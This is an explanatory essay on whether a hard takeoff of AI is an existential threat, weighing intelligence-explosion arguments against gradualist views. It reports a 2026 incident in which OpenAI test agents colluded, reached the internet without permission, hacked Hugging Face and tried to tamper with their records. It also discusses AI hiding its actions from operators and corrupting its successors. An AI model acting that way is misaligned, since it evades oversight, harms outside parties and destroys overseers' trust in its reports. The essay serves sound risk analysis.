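# Is a Hard Takeoff of Artificial General Intelligence a Credible Existential Threat, and Could OpenAI Cause One?

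## What a hard takeoff is and what the threat claim requires

A hard takeoff is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months or less, because AI systems have taken over much of the work of improving AI. Some researchers think this could cause human extinction or leave humanity without control over its future. Others expect AI to become just as powerful, but over years and in visible stages. Some people think the threat is not credible at all.

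For decades this was mostly a subject for internet forums and a few philosophers, but in 2026 it reached the business press. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast that summer, "We are now, like, in the singularity", a loose name for the moment when machines begin to speed up their own development. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported the remark and added that this process is not fully automated, because people still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computing sites.

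That autumn METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published a study of OpenAI's rival Anthropic. METR found that, for well-specified tasks, the pace of Anthropic's progress had probably about doubled since October 2025, compared with the year and a half before. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes for himself in *Iron Makes Iron*, says some readers reported that the finding made them feel physically ill. Others complained that Anthropic had redacted data, or pointed out that its spending on computing power was growing even faster. Lee and Thompson (2026), in *The five most important debates in AI right now*, list the arrival of self-improving AI in 2027 as one of the five, along with the AI bubble and chip sales to China.

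Many people who build these systems take the danger seriously. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The sample leans towards people already engaged with the subject. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, finding some through papers on self-improvement and others through contacts in an AI safety training programme. Even in this group, the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the AI company staff.

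### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A hard takeoff, also called a fast takeoff or "FOOM", takes months or less, which is too little time for institutions to respond. A gradual takeoff, also called soft, slow or continuous, takes years.

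People sometimes disagree about how long a takeoff would last only because they define its end differently. Chalmers (2010), in the philosophical analysis *The Singularity*, defines superintelligence as at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes it as a system more capable than large organisations of humans. Even if two people agree about how AI will develop, the one who sets a higher threshold for superintelligence will expect a longer takeoff.

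The start of a takeoff is also unclear. AI is above human level in some fields and below it in others, so nobody could name the month in which a takeoff starts. Genewein and colleagues credit AI with a proof about the equations of fluid flow. But Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that GPT-6, an OpenAI model, fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers finish in hours or days.

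Recursive self-improvement means AI helping to make better AI, which in turn helps more. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term broadly enough to include cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. By that definition, recursive self-improvement has already begun, but this doesn't imply that there will be a hard takeoff.

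An intelligence explosion is the strong case of recursive improvement. Chan and colleagues define it as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. It is not quite the same as a hard takeoff, because an explosion could end before AI reaches superintelligence, and because recursive improvement is only one of the four routes from AGI to superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues describe. The others are scaling up existing AGI, a new paradigm in AI, and large collectives of AI agents.

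### Good's argument

This reasoning comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which later writers date to 1965 or 1966, Good (1966) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could design even better ones, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

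Good was hopeful about the prospect. His paper opens by stating that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine, and he called it the last invention that people need ever make. In the version that Gizmodo prints, he adds a condition in the same sentence, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. Chalmers and Ord both stop quoting before that condition, although much of the later argument about danger depends on it.

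Chalmers breaks the reasoning into three premises: there will be AI at least as intelligent as people, that AI will soon lead to AI more intelligent than any person, and this will soon lead to AI far more intelligent than any person. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, lack of motivation or active prevention. So if a government stopped the explosion by banning the research, that would not refute the argument.

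Good's argument gives a reason to expect each machine to design a better one, but no reason to expect any particular amount of improvement. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% more capable than itself, that successor designs one 5% more capable, and the gains keep halving. The machines would keep improving forever, but none would ever be more than about 21% more capable than the first. An explosion requires gains that hold up from one generation to the next, and whether they would is an empirical question about research.

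Time needs an argument of its own. Chalmers traces one to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and to a short version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, in 1996. Suppose that computer speed doubles with every two years of work, and that human-level AIs running on those computers do the work. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. The total is

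2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

and within those four years speed passes every finite level. Physics forbids the infinite ending, as Chalmers says, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes in it. They take such models as a possible description of part of the path, up to the point where some limit takes over. The result also depends on every round taking half as long as the one before. If some part of the cycle has a fixed length, the sum no longer converges.

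### How long a takeoff lasts

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by duration in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group on the book, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A hard takeoff defined as "months or less" covers all of his fast class and the quick end of his moderate class. Bostrom cared about duration because it determines which responses are feasible. People could negotiate treaties and build new institutions over decades, but in a takeoff of a few days they could use only what they had already prepared.

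Bostrom also gave a simple formula for the speed:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected effort to climb steeply after a point he called crossover, where the system's own work drives most of its further improvement. He expected recalcitrance to fall, or at least not to rise much. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he did not rule out a slow one.

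The reading-group summary finds this unpersuasive, chiefly because crossover might be a long way off, and gives an example from Google. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster and its employees spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, the improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement comes about 1.0005 times faster. This feedback loop is real but has almost no effect. A loop begins to matter when the product does a large share of the work on its next version, which is why much of the current dispute is about how much AI research AI now does.

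### Speed and date

How long a takeoff lasts is separate from when it begins. Bostrom measures its length from the arrival of human-level AI, whenever that comes. A takeoff could start in 2090 and last a week, or start next year and last decades.

Chalmers expected human-level AI to arrive late but to be surpassed quickly. In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised to see it within three decades, and he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half. But he thought "within years" was a reasonable guess for each step beyond human level. The difference between arrival date and takeoff speed matters when people weigh old forecasts. According to Chalmers, Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Yudkowsky predicted in 1996 that a singularity would happen by 2021, an estimate he later dropped. Both dates have passed, which counts against the forecasters' timing but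 is only weak evidence about how long a takeoff would last once AI reached human level.

In this debate, "timelines" refers to dates. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, explains the word as how long people expect AI to take to reach various milestones. Forecasts that make headlines often combine several claims. For example, Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a potential takeover by AIs within 6 to 12 months. His warning includes a date, a speed and a loss of control, and a reader could accept any one of these without the others.

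### The chain of claims

The claim that a hard takeoff threatens humanity's existence needs five things to be true:

1. AI systems can do AI research, or nearly all of it.
2. The resulting loop accelerates progress, and the gains do not die out after a round or two.
3. The acceleration is strong enough to carry AI from human level to superintelligence within months.
4. People lose control, in the sense that they can no longer correct, contain or shut down the AI systems.
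5. The loss is permanent or fatal.

Critics often dispute only one link. The futurist Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that no explosion is imminent. Noah Smith, who hosts the essay on his blog, writes in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that Naam points to OpenAI data showing AI automating only short chunks of the research process. Better models could remove this doubt about automation. Naam also argues that each increase in AI capability speeds up research by less than the one before, which would remain a problem even if AI did every task in the laboratory. The podcaster Patel (2026) takes the other side in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* and expects superintelligence by 2030.

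Ball opposes letting AI systems control the development of their successors with little practical human oversight. He regards this as a relatively narrow risk that law can address. He does not object to using AI to improve AI, which he calls a longstanding practice. Someone with his view need not worry about AI research accelerating, so long as people keep actual control of it.

Speed matters for control mainly because it leaves people less time to respond. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that an intelligence explosion would leave little time for long deliberation or slow trial and error. Ord adds that bigger jumps between successive models would keep society from learning from the harm done by moderately powerful systems.

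An existential threat is a threat of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. If engineers lost control of a system for a week and then shut it down, that would be an accident, perhaps a terrible one, but not an existential catastrophe. Chan and colleagues place "the marginalization or extinction of humanity" at the extreme end of a range of catastrophes that loss of control might lead to. They also note that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, since experiments, supply chains and regulation all take time. If so, people might still have time to regain control of an escaped AI system before the loss became permanent.

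### Danger without a hard takeoff

Only the third claim in the chain is about months. Without it the other four still describe a possible disaster, one that arrives through a gradual takeoff. Let H stand for a hard takeoff, G for a gradual one and C for a permanent loss of control, extinction included. If C can come about only through a takeoff, then

P(C) = P(H) × P(C | H) + P(G) × P(C | G),

where P(C | H) is the probability of C if H happens. Some invented numbers show how this works. Give a hard takeoff a probability of 20% and a gradual one 60%, and suppose that control is lost for good in 30% of hard takeoffs and 10% of gradual ones. Each route then adds 6 percentage points, for a total of 12%. Someone who became certain that a hard takeoff was impossible, and moved its 20% to the gradual case, would bring the total down to 8%.

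The gradual route is plausible because some of the mechanisms do not depend on speed. Chan and colleagues argue that as people do less of the research, they could lose both the opportunity and the expertise to find faults in it. A misaligned AI system, meaning one that does not pursue what its developers intend, could also corrupt the successors it helps to build, whether that takes five weeks or five years. A gradual takeoff does give people more warning and more chances to act on it.

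A hard takeoff would not have to end badly, either. If the developers had solved alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what they intend, the same acceleration could bring medical cures forward by years or decades. And some dangers of an explosion are not part of the chain. The worries that Field and colleagues heard most often were the concentration of power and progress accelerating in secret. A small group of people could seize power even with AI systems that obeyed them perfectly.

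### The two claims about companies

People often add two claims to these five. One is that a single company, such as OpenAI, could start the process. The other is that OpenAI's stated mission about AGI is evidence that it could.

OpenAI, founded in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, is a San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Field and colleagues report that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has described a plan to build automated researchers that improve AI. Axios reports that the company recently brought in Lilian Weng to lead its work on recursive self-improvement.

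Such a company's ability to set off a hard takeoff depends on whether it has the models, the computing power and enough of the research process in-house to run the loop itself. The economist Robin Hanson, reviewing Bostrom's book, doubted that any single project could quickly match the capacity of the rest of the world. The mission statement is much less direct evidence, because a company can want AGI and be unable to build it, and a company with no mission statement could set off a takeoff by accident. The statement is evidence of ability only to the extent that a company without the ability would have been less likely to publish it.

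## The case that self-improving AI could escape human control

Good argued that each machine could design a better one, but he gave no reason to expect the gains to last. Yudkowsky (2013) looked for such a reason in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He asked how much intelligence an AI gains by using its intelligence to improve itself, which he called the return on cognitive reinvestment.

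He illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. Because that number, called k, was above 1, the reaction kept growing, doubling every two minutes until Fermi's team shut it down 28 minutes later. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out after a delay. With the same k and no delay, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the speed of a chain reaction depends on both how large the returns are and how long they take to arrive. An AI that can rewrite its software and run the new version the same day has almost no delay, unlike one that must wait for a new chip factory before it can benefit from its own ideas.

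Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes for AI. If k is below 1, each improvement makes the next one so much harder that progress fizzles out, and millions of artificial geniuses achieve little more than one would. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the whole world economy. He attributed roughly this view to Robin Hanson, who had predicted an economy that doubles in somewhere between a month and a year. If k is far above 1 and the gains return quickly, a single AI system can leave everyone else behind.

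### Why Yudkowsky expected large returns

His main evidence for large returns was human evolution. If intelligence became much harder to improve as it rose, evolution should have needed far longer for each successive step from early hominids to modern humans, and he saw no sign of that in the fossil record. Natural selection had no foresight, and the brains it produced played no part in designing the next ones. Yudkowsky argued that if blind, steady pressure could raise intelligence this far, a mind that pushed harder as it got smarter would improve much faster. He also thought there was plenty of room above the human level, since most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads.

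People reinvest money to get more money, and the result is steady growth. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, asked why intelligence should behave differently. Yudkowsky's paper contains an answer. People could not use the gains from farming, science and computers to make their own brains bigger or faster, but an AI could make such improvements to itself.

The evolutionary evidence is limited, though, because it comes from one lineage. Yudkowsky granted that selection for intelligence probably grew stronger over that period, in which case returns might have been diminishing despite the steady gains. He also granted that the difficulty of improving intelligence almost certainly follows a different curve for engineers than it did for evolution. He presented the size of the returns as an open problem and hoped that others would state their theories precisely enough that historical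 evidence could refute some of them.

Yudkowsky was also unsure what would trigger an intelligence explosion. Good had assumed a machine that surpasses every human at everything, which Yudkowsky thought was far more than necessary. An AI less clever than human computer scientists might be enough if it could try many more improvements and put each one to use immediately. But he allowed that an AI might contribute little until it could do real computer science, just as mice would be no good at redesigning mice. He thought any particular advance had much less than a 50% chance of triggering an explosion, but that the chance of some advance doing so in the coming decades was much higher.

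In his scenario, an AI that is already improving itself learns to predict the structure of proteins, orders custom-made ones from laboratories and uses them to build molecular machines. In 2020 AlphaFold, a specialised system from DeepMind, largely solved structure prediction without any takeoff, and no molecular machines followed. This doesn't refute his argument about returns, but it suggests that he underestimated the gap between solving a scientific problem and gaining physical power from the solution.

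### How much effort AI could add

Under Bostrom's formula, a takeoff could be fast either because AI is easy to improve or because a great deal of effort goes into improving it. He thought AI might be easy to improve if developers needed only one more insight, if they could buy far more hardware for it, or if a system that had just learned to read well could absorb the whole internet.

Grace doubted these reasons in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6*. She wrote that developers would probably have used up the spare hardware and the unread text on their way to human-level AI, and that each of these gains comes only once. She was largely right about the text. Today's models learn from internet data, and Chan and colleagues report that after 2028 the supply is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. That leaves effort as the main reason to expect a fast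 takeoff, and Grace complained that Bostrom didn't say how much effort would grow.

Chan and colleagues do give a number. Their paper appeared in September 2026 and has 22 authors, including the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They estimate how many researchers' worth of work a single company could get from AI with the computing power it has now. AI models read and write in tokens, which are short pieces of text. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and on a test made up of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, or one working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives

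10,000,000,000,000 / 500,000 = 20,000,000 researchers.

Chan and colleagues allow for an error of about a factor of ten either way, giving a range of 2 million to 200 million, while the leading AI companies employ thousands of people.

The estimate assumes that AI systems have reached the level of expert researchers and that running them costs about as much as running today's models, and neither is certain. It also assumes that OpenAI would use all of its capacity to run models for research, leaving none for customers. Twenty million researchers would not make discoveries thousands of times faster than a few thousand do, because many would repeat each other's work or wait for each other's results. Even so, the estimate shows that once a company had an AI good enough to do research, it could run millions of copies on the machines it already owned.

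### How the loop would work

Chan and colleagues argue that as AI gets better at AI research, it adds to the research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI, which adds to the workforce again. Better AI might mean smarter AI researchers or, if the new software needs less computing power, more of them on the same machines.

They argue that if today's human researchers were a tenth as numerous or worked a tenth as fast, AI progress would probably slow dramatically, so it is reasonable to think that a vast increase in either would speed it up.

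This kind of feedback is not new, since engineers already use computers to design better computers. But people still did much of the work, and a better computer could not provide more engineers. Chan and colleagues think AI may differ because it could take over a growing share of the tasks. Each improvement would then speed up more of the process, until people no longer slowed any of it down.

They concentrate on software because a company can put an improved model to work on research as soon as it is ready, whereas better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction. In Yudkowsky's reactor analogy, software has a much shorter delay than hardware. AI could eventually speed up chip-making too, but the self-improvement loop does not depend on it.

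Chan and colleagues cite a finding that the price of running a model at a fixed level of ability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. If better software explained the whole drop, a company could run 100 times as many AI researchers on the same machines after about two years at the slowest rate, or about eight months at the fastest. Some of the drop came from cheaper hardware, so the true times would be longer. By comparison, the number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold.

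### What could slow it down

Chan and colleagues name several frictions and do not claim to have ruled them out. One is that discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. The estimates the paper relies on suggest that AI research could overcome this effect, but the data are limited. Another is that researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this friction mixed.

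Training data could also run short. In mathematics and coding, companies have partly got around this by letting models learn from whether their own attempts succeed. AI research suits that method because an AI can change a program, run it and measure the result. In biology, testing an idea may require a slow and expensive experiment. So the loop could produce an AI that is superhuman at AI research long before it is superhuman at everything.

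Some research tasks may also be hard to automate. In one theoretical model, fast enough automation of everything else could still produce an explosion, but nobody has good data on which tasks those will be. Finally, some steps take time, such as large training runs, which can last three months or more. Chan and colleagues say they have no direct evidence on how much this would slow the loop.

They also have to assume that AI will get good enough at research to start the process. They base this on the trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, and some tentative projections show AI handling months-long research projects by mid-2028. They expect much more automation over the next few years and consider full automation in that period a serious possibility, but they do not predict it.

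They conclude that there is "a coherent pathway" to an intelligence explosion and that it is consistent with the evidence. Much slower paths are also consistent with the evidence. They do not claim that an explosion is certain, and they think the productivity gains from AI have not yet reached the level that would trigger one, though the newest systems are probably getting close.

### Why a more capable AI might work against people

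An intelligence explosion would make AI powerful, but it takes a separate argument to show that this power would be dangerous. Yudkowsky's argument adds three ideas to the explosion itself:

- **Orthogonality:** an AI can combine almost any goal with a high level of intelligence. A very clever system could care only about the number of paperclips in the world.
- **Instrumental convergence:** whatever an AI wants, it will usually do better with more energy and materials, and if nobody changes its goals. It could therefore harm people without any wish to, simply by taking what they need.
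- **Complexity of value:** what people care about is too complicated for a short instruction such as "make humans happy" to capture.

If all three are true, the first AI to go through an explosion could largely determine the future, and its developers would have to get its goals right beforehand. Bostrom argued along similar lines. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of his book, lists orthogonality and instrumental convergence among his premises, along with the claim that a superintelligence could bring any resource on Earth under its control. According to the map, he concluded that extinction is "a plausible default outcome" of an explosion, rather than an inevitable one. Yudkowsky didn't think extinction was inevitable either, because he believed people could in principle build an AI that kept good goals as it improved, though he expected this to be very difficult.

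These ideas are philosophical, and people sometimes read too much into them. Orthogonality means that a paperclip-obsessed superintelligence is possible, but it does not establish how often the training methods companies actually use will produce an AI with harmful goals.

Chan and colleagues rely more on the behavior of current systems. Their main example is a July 2026 incident at OpenAI, which had given about 1,200 AI agents a set of hacking tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents found a way to exchange messages, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. The incident is good evidence that AI systems can escape their intended limits and work together against their developers' instructions, but much weaker evidence that they have lasting goals of their own or could keep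 people from regaining control.

### What speed adds to the danger

All of these problems could also arise in a gradual takeoff. Ord gives several reasons why self-improvement would make them worse, most of which are about speed.

Self-improving AI would probably speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them, so safety work could fall behind. AI can run experiments on itself day and night, but a company's managers still need time to think and a legislature still needs time to pass a law. As a hypothetical example, suppose AI makes research on new capabilities ten times faster. If it also speeds up half of safety work tenfold, but the other half is human deliberation that takes as long as before, safety work as a whole would go only about 1.8 times faster.

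Chan and colleagues make a similar point about biology. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. They expect less of a mismatch in computer security, where attackers and defenders could both work at the speed of AI. They also allow that AI could speed up safety research, which would shrink the gap. How much it shrinks depends on whether people can trust safety research done by the systems they are trying to make safe.

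A fast takeoff would also leave less time to learn from failures. The Hugging Face attack was serious, but METR and Redwood Research could still investigate it, and they published their findings the next month. If AI had been progressing ten times as fast, OpenAI could have made ten months' worth of progress at today's rate before the report came out, and the lessons would have been about systems it had already replaced.

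An automated laboratory would also give a misaligned system several ways to corrupt its successors, because AI would write their code, prepare their training data and run many of the safety tests. In a human laboratory, a saboteur has to fool colleagues who can check his work and don't share his aims. But millions of AI researchers might be copies of one or two models, so if one copy had a hidden fault, most of the others would have it too.

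### When a lead of months becomes decisive

Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a big enough lead in technology and other resources to allow complete world domination. Today, a lead of a few months in AI gives a company nothing like that. But if progress accelerates, a lead of the same length would represent much more progress. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the best freely downloadable models are four months behind the best closed ones. If AI progressed ten times as fast and the gap stayed at four months, the leaders would be ahead by more than three years of progress at today's rate.

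Yudkowsky imagined an even more extreme case, in which the leading AI project is only seven days ahead of its nearest rival. If the leader's AI makes an enormous jump in that week, it could shut the rival down before the rival makes the same jump. He thought this would be more likely under certain conditions, such as when there are few projects and they keep their research secret and can't easily use one another's improvements. If AI developers traded their discoveries instead, many systems would advance together and none would get far ahead. Yudkowsky thought a single winner was more likely, but he said the rapid progress of open-source chess programs had made him less sure.

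In the discussion under Grace's post, Paul Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change in capability could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise. Without such a change, he saw little reason to treat AI differently from other technologies. He estimated that even if a team with a billion-dollar budget became 1,000 times more productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries.

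Even if no AI escapes human control, a government could use AI to dominate other countries. Chan and colleagues warn that it could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that its rivals might attack first to prevent this. They also say that the spread of AI to other companies and countries could help keep any one of them in check.

People who accept most of this argument can still disagree about what to do. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting if only the interests of people alive today are counted.

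## The case that AI will accelerate gradually

Gradualists think AI's effects will build up across many companies, with weaker systems making a visible difference before stronger ones arrive. They agree that AI will help to build better AI, and most expect it to change the world enormously. The economist Robin Hanson made the best-known early case for gradualism in 2008, arguing with Yudkowsky on a blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts along with a live debate from 2011.

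Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that the risks deserved attention. They disagreed about the chance that a single AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful suddenly and without warning, which Hanson put below 1% and Yudkowsky put above 10%. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, calls Hanson a critic of the "local" explosion, one that happens inside a single small project.

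### Many small innovations

Hanson asked his readers to imagine UberTool, a company whose tools are good for making better tools. It keeps its improvements secret until it is productive enough to take over most industries. He thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. Engelbart saw by 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed the public the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. These inventions were influential, but they didn't make his team radically productive, even at improving its own tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that a good tool takes thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

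He expected AI to work the same way. He distinguished an AI's architecture, meaning its few most important design features, from its content, meaning its many smaller parts, including what it knows. If AI improves mainly by gaining content, and developers share standards and copy one another, the whole industry might grow very quickly without any one project getting far ahead.

For one project to break away, it would need a series of powerful architectural insights, each helping it find the next. Hanson imagined twenty of them, each making the system twice as effective:

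2²⁰ ≈ 1,000,000.

Hanson thought even a millionfold gain would be nowhere near enough, because he was comparing a small AI with the productive capacity of the whole world. Yudkowsky guessed that once an AI could improve itself, a gain of between a hundredfold and a millionfold would let it invent molecular machines. By that estimate, Hanson's twenty insights might be plenty. But Hanson also doubted that AI researchers would find so many big insights in quick succession, and requiring a smaller gain only partly answers that doubt.

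Yudkowsky's best evidence for big insights was that human brains are not very different from chimpanzee brains, yet only humans build power stations. Hanson attributed this difference to culture. Language let people pass on what they discovered, so each generation had more to build on, and chimpanzees never accumulated enough to get started. If he is right, even the rise of humans came largely from small innovations adding up.

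Hanson also drew on economic history. Many parts of an economy speed one another up, yet the economy as a whole usually grows at a steady exponential rate. He counted only three large, lasting accelerations in the past few million years, which came with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and he thought the gains had spread more equally each time. Still, he thought past trends pointed to another transition sometime in the next century, which would last several years and leave the world economy growing 100 to 1,000 times faster.

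Some of Hanson's forecasts have aged badly. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he thought the first AIs would be uploaded human brains, but machine learning has progressed much faster than brain uploading. He also saw promise in Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense knowledge by hand. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said human-level AI was probably at least a century away.

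Hanson's argument about innovation has done better. Today's language models depend on huge amounts of text and computing power, and Sam Altman has described GPT-4 as improving on GPT-3 in a hundred little ways rather than a few big ones. These models did all grow out of one big insight, the transformer, which is a simple and powerful architecture. But Google researchers published it in 2017 and rival companies soon used it too, as Hanson would have expected. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), he was still sceptical of a sudden local takeoff.

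### Mediocre AI before excellent AI

Paul Christiano later became the leading defender of the gradual view. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) relies less than Hanson does on how many companies share the progress. Christiano's first premise is that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build, so somebody will probably build it first. His second is that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would still have almost as much effect on economic growth and military power. If both premises are true, AI will transform the world before anyone builds a superintelligence.

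The same reasoning applies to self-improvement. An AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before one that is excellent at it, and will improve AI more slowly. In a discussion with Yudkowsky, Christiano said that developers could measure how well AI makes further progress without human help, and he expected that ability to rise continuously. When AI first overtook human researchers, it would be improving AI at about the pace they had reached. The pace could then keep rising, but it would not jump from human speed to a thousand times that.

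Christiano thought the history of technology supported gradual acceleration, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He thought the best argument against this view was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. If an AI slightly below human level were as useless to the economy as a chimpanzee, the world would change little until AI reached human level. But evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for scientific ability. Companies will train AIs below human level to be useful, so Christiano expected them to be far more useful than chimpanzees.

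In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky replied to the 2018 post passage by passage. He accepted that any powerful AI would have precursors, but denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the impact. An hour before Fermi's reactor reached a self-sustaining reaction, it was close but still could not sustain one. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first aeroplane, but those prototypes were not just slightly slower aeroplanes.

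He gave deception as an example. An AI that could hide 95% of its actions from its operators would expect them to catch it, so it would behave well, but one that could hide everything might attack. A small gain in the ability to hide could therefore cause a sudden change in behaviour.

Yudkowsky offered such cases as counterexamples. They show that steady technical progress can have sudden effects, but not that AI research has a threshold of this kind. So far, AI systems that cannot run a research project on their own have still been useful for writing code, as Christiano's argument would lead us to expect.

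### A test in world output

To make the disagreement precise, Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles over a single year. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

At 3% growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires about 19% growth a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Suppose output starts at 100. If it rises to 119, 141, 168 and 200 over four years and then reaches 400 in the fifth, the takeoff is slow. If it grows at 3% for four years, reaching about 113, and then jumps to 226 in the fifth, the takeoff is fast. Christiano at one point put the chance of a slow takeoff at about 70%.

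The takeoff he calls "slow" would not be very slow. AI Impacts, a research group, compares his test with Bostrom's scale, on which a takeoff of four or five years would count as moderate rather than slow.

The test also doesn't rule out a hard takeoff, because it depends on the order in which output doubles, not on the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. AI below human level could double world output over four years, and a later system could then go from human level to superintelligence in three months. This would count as a slow takeoff under Christiano's test even though it meets the definition of a hard takeoff used here.

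Economic output may also be a poor guide to what AI can do. Yudkowsky pointed out that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and that bureaucracy caused most of the remaining delay. Designing one in an hour would add almost nothing to growth. He expected the economy to grow at about 5% a year until a powerful AI suddenly killed everyone. In that case output would never double in a year, so Christiano's test would have no result. Even if people survived, they could lose control of AI before growth accelerated. An early rise in output would be good evidence for a gradual takeoff, but the lack of one would not show that AI was still weak.

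### Weak and strong recursion

In November 2026 Dean Ball, writing for himself and not for OpenAI, distinguished two ways a technology can help improve itself. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself, as when smiths used iron to make more iron and railways carried the materials for more railways. In strong recursion, a technology can plan and develop its successor on its own. Ball believes this has never happened. Even people, who pass their knowledge on to their children, do not design their children's brains.

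Ball sees plenty of evidence for weak recursion in AI and almost none for strong recursion. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled concerned "well-specified tasks", and he suspects that the people specifying them are often human researchers working towards goals that their managers set. He also thinks the amount of computing power a company can afford limits how much AI work it can use.

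Ball's distinction between weak and strong recursion concerns who directs the research, not how fast it goes. He himself says weak recursion could bring faster gains over the next year or so than anyone has seen so far. Suppose human decisions take up a tenth of the time in a research project and AI does everything else almost instantly. The project would go nearly ten times as fast, and people would still choose its goals. At that rate, a company could make almost a decade's progress in a year without strong recursion.

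The line between research directed by people and research directed by AI may also be hard to see from inside a company. Researchers could begin by choosing every experiment, then approve plans that AI had written, and end up approving plans they barely understood. By then they would hardly be directing the research, but the change would not have happened on any single day.

### How smooth growth can look like a jump

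A gradual takeoff can also end much faster than it begins. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* explains why, using a model published by Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. The model estimates how long AI will take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%. Early AI speeds up research a little, and later AI does most of the research, so the first stages take slightly less time than people would otherwise expect and the last stages take much less.

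Someone who sees only a company's public releases may not notice the acceleration until it is well under way. Suppose a capability starts at 1 and doubles every four months in the first year, then every two months in the second. The company releases a model only at the start and end of each year.

| Month | Inside the company | Latest public release |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 4 | 1 |
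| 12 | 8 | 8 |
| 14 | 16 | 8 |
| 16 | 32 | 8 |
| 18 | 64 | 8 |
| 20 | 128 | 8 |
| 22 | 256 | 8 |
| 24 | 512 | 512 |

The company's staff see capability grow by about 19% a month in the first year and 41% a month in the second. The public sees an eightfold improvement after the first year and a 64-fold improvement after the second. Anyone who expected the second year to repeat the first would predict 64 times the starting capability at month 24. The company reaches that level six months earlier, and the model it releases at month 24 is eight times better than predicted.

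More frequent releases would shrink the jumps. If the company released a model every two months in the second year, the public would see capability double with each release and notice the change of pace early. A model that scores 64 times higher on some measure also need not be 64 times as useful or as dangerous.

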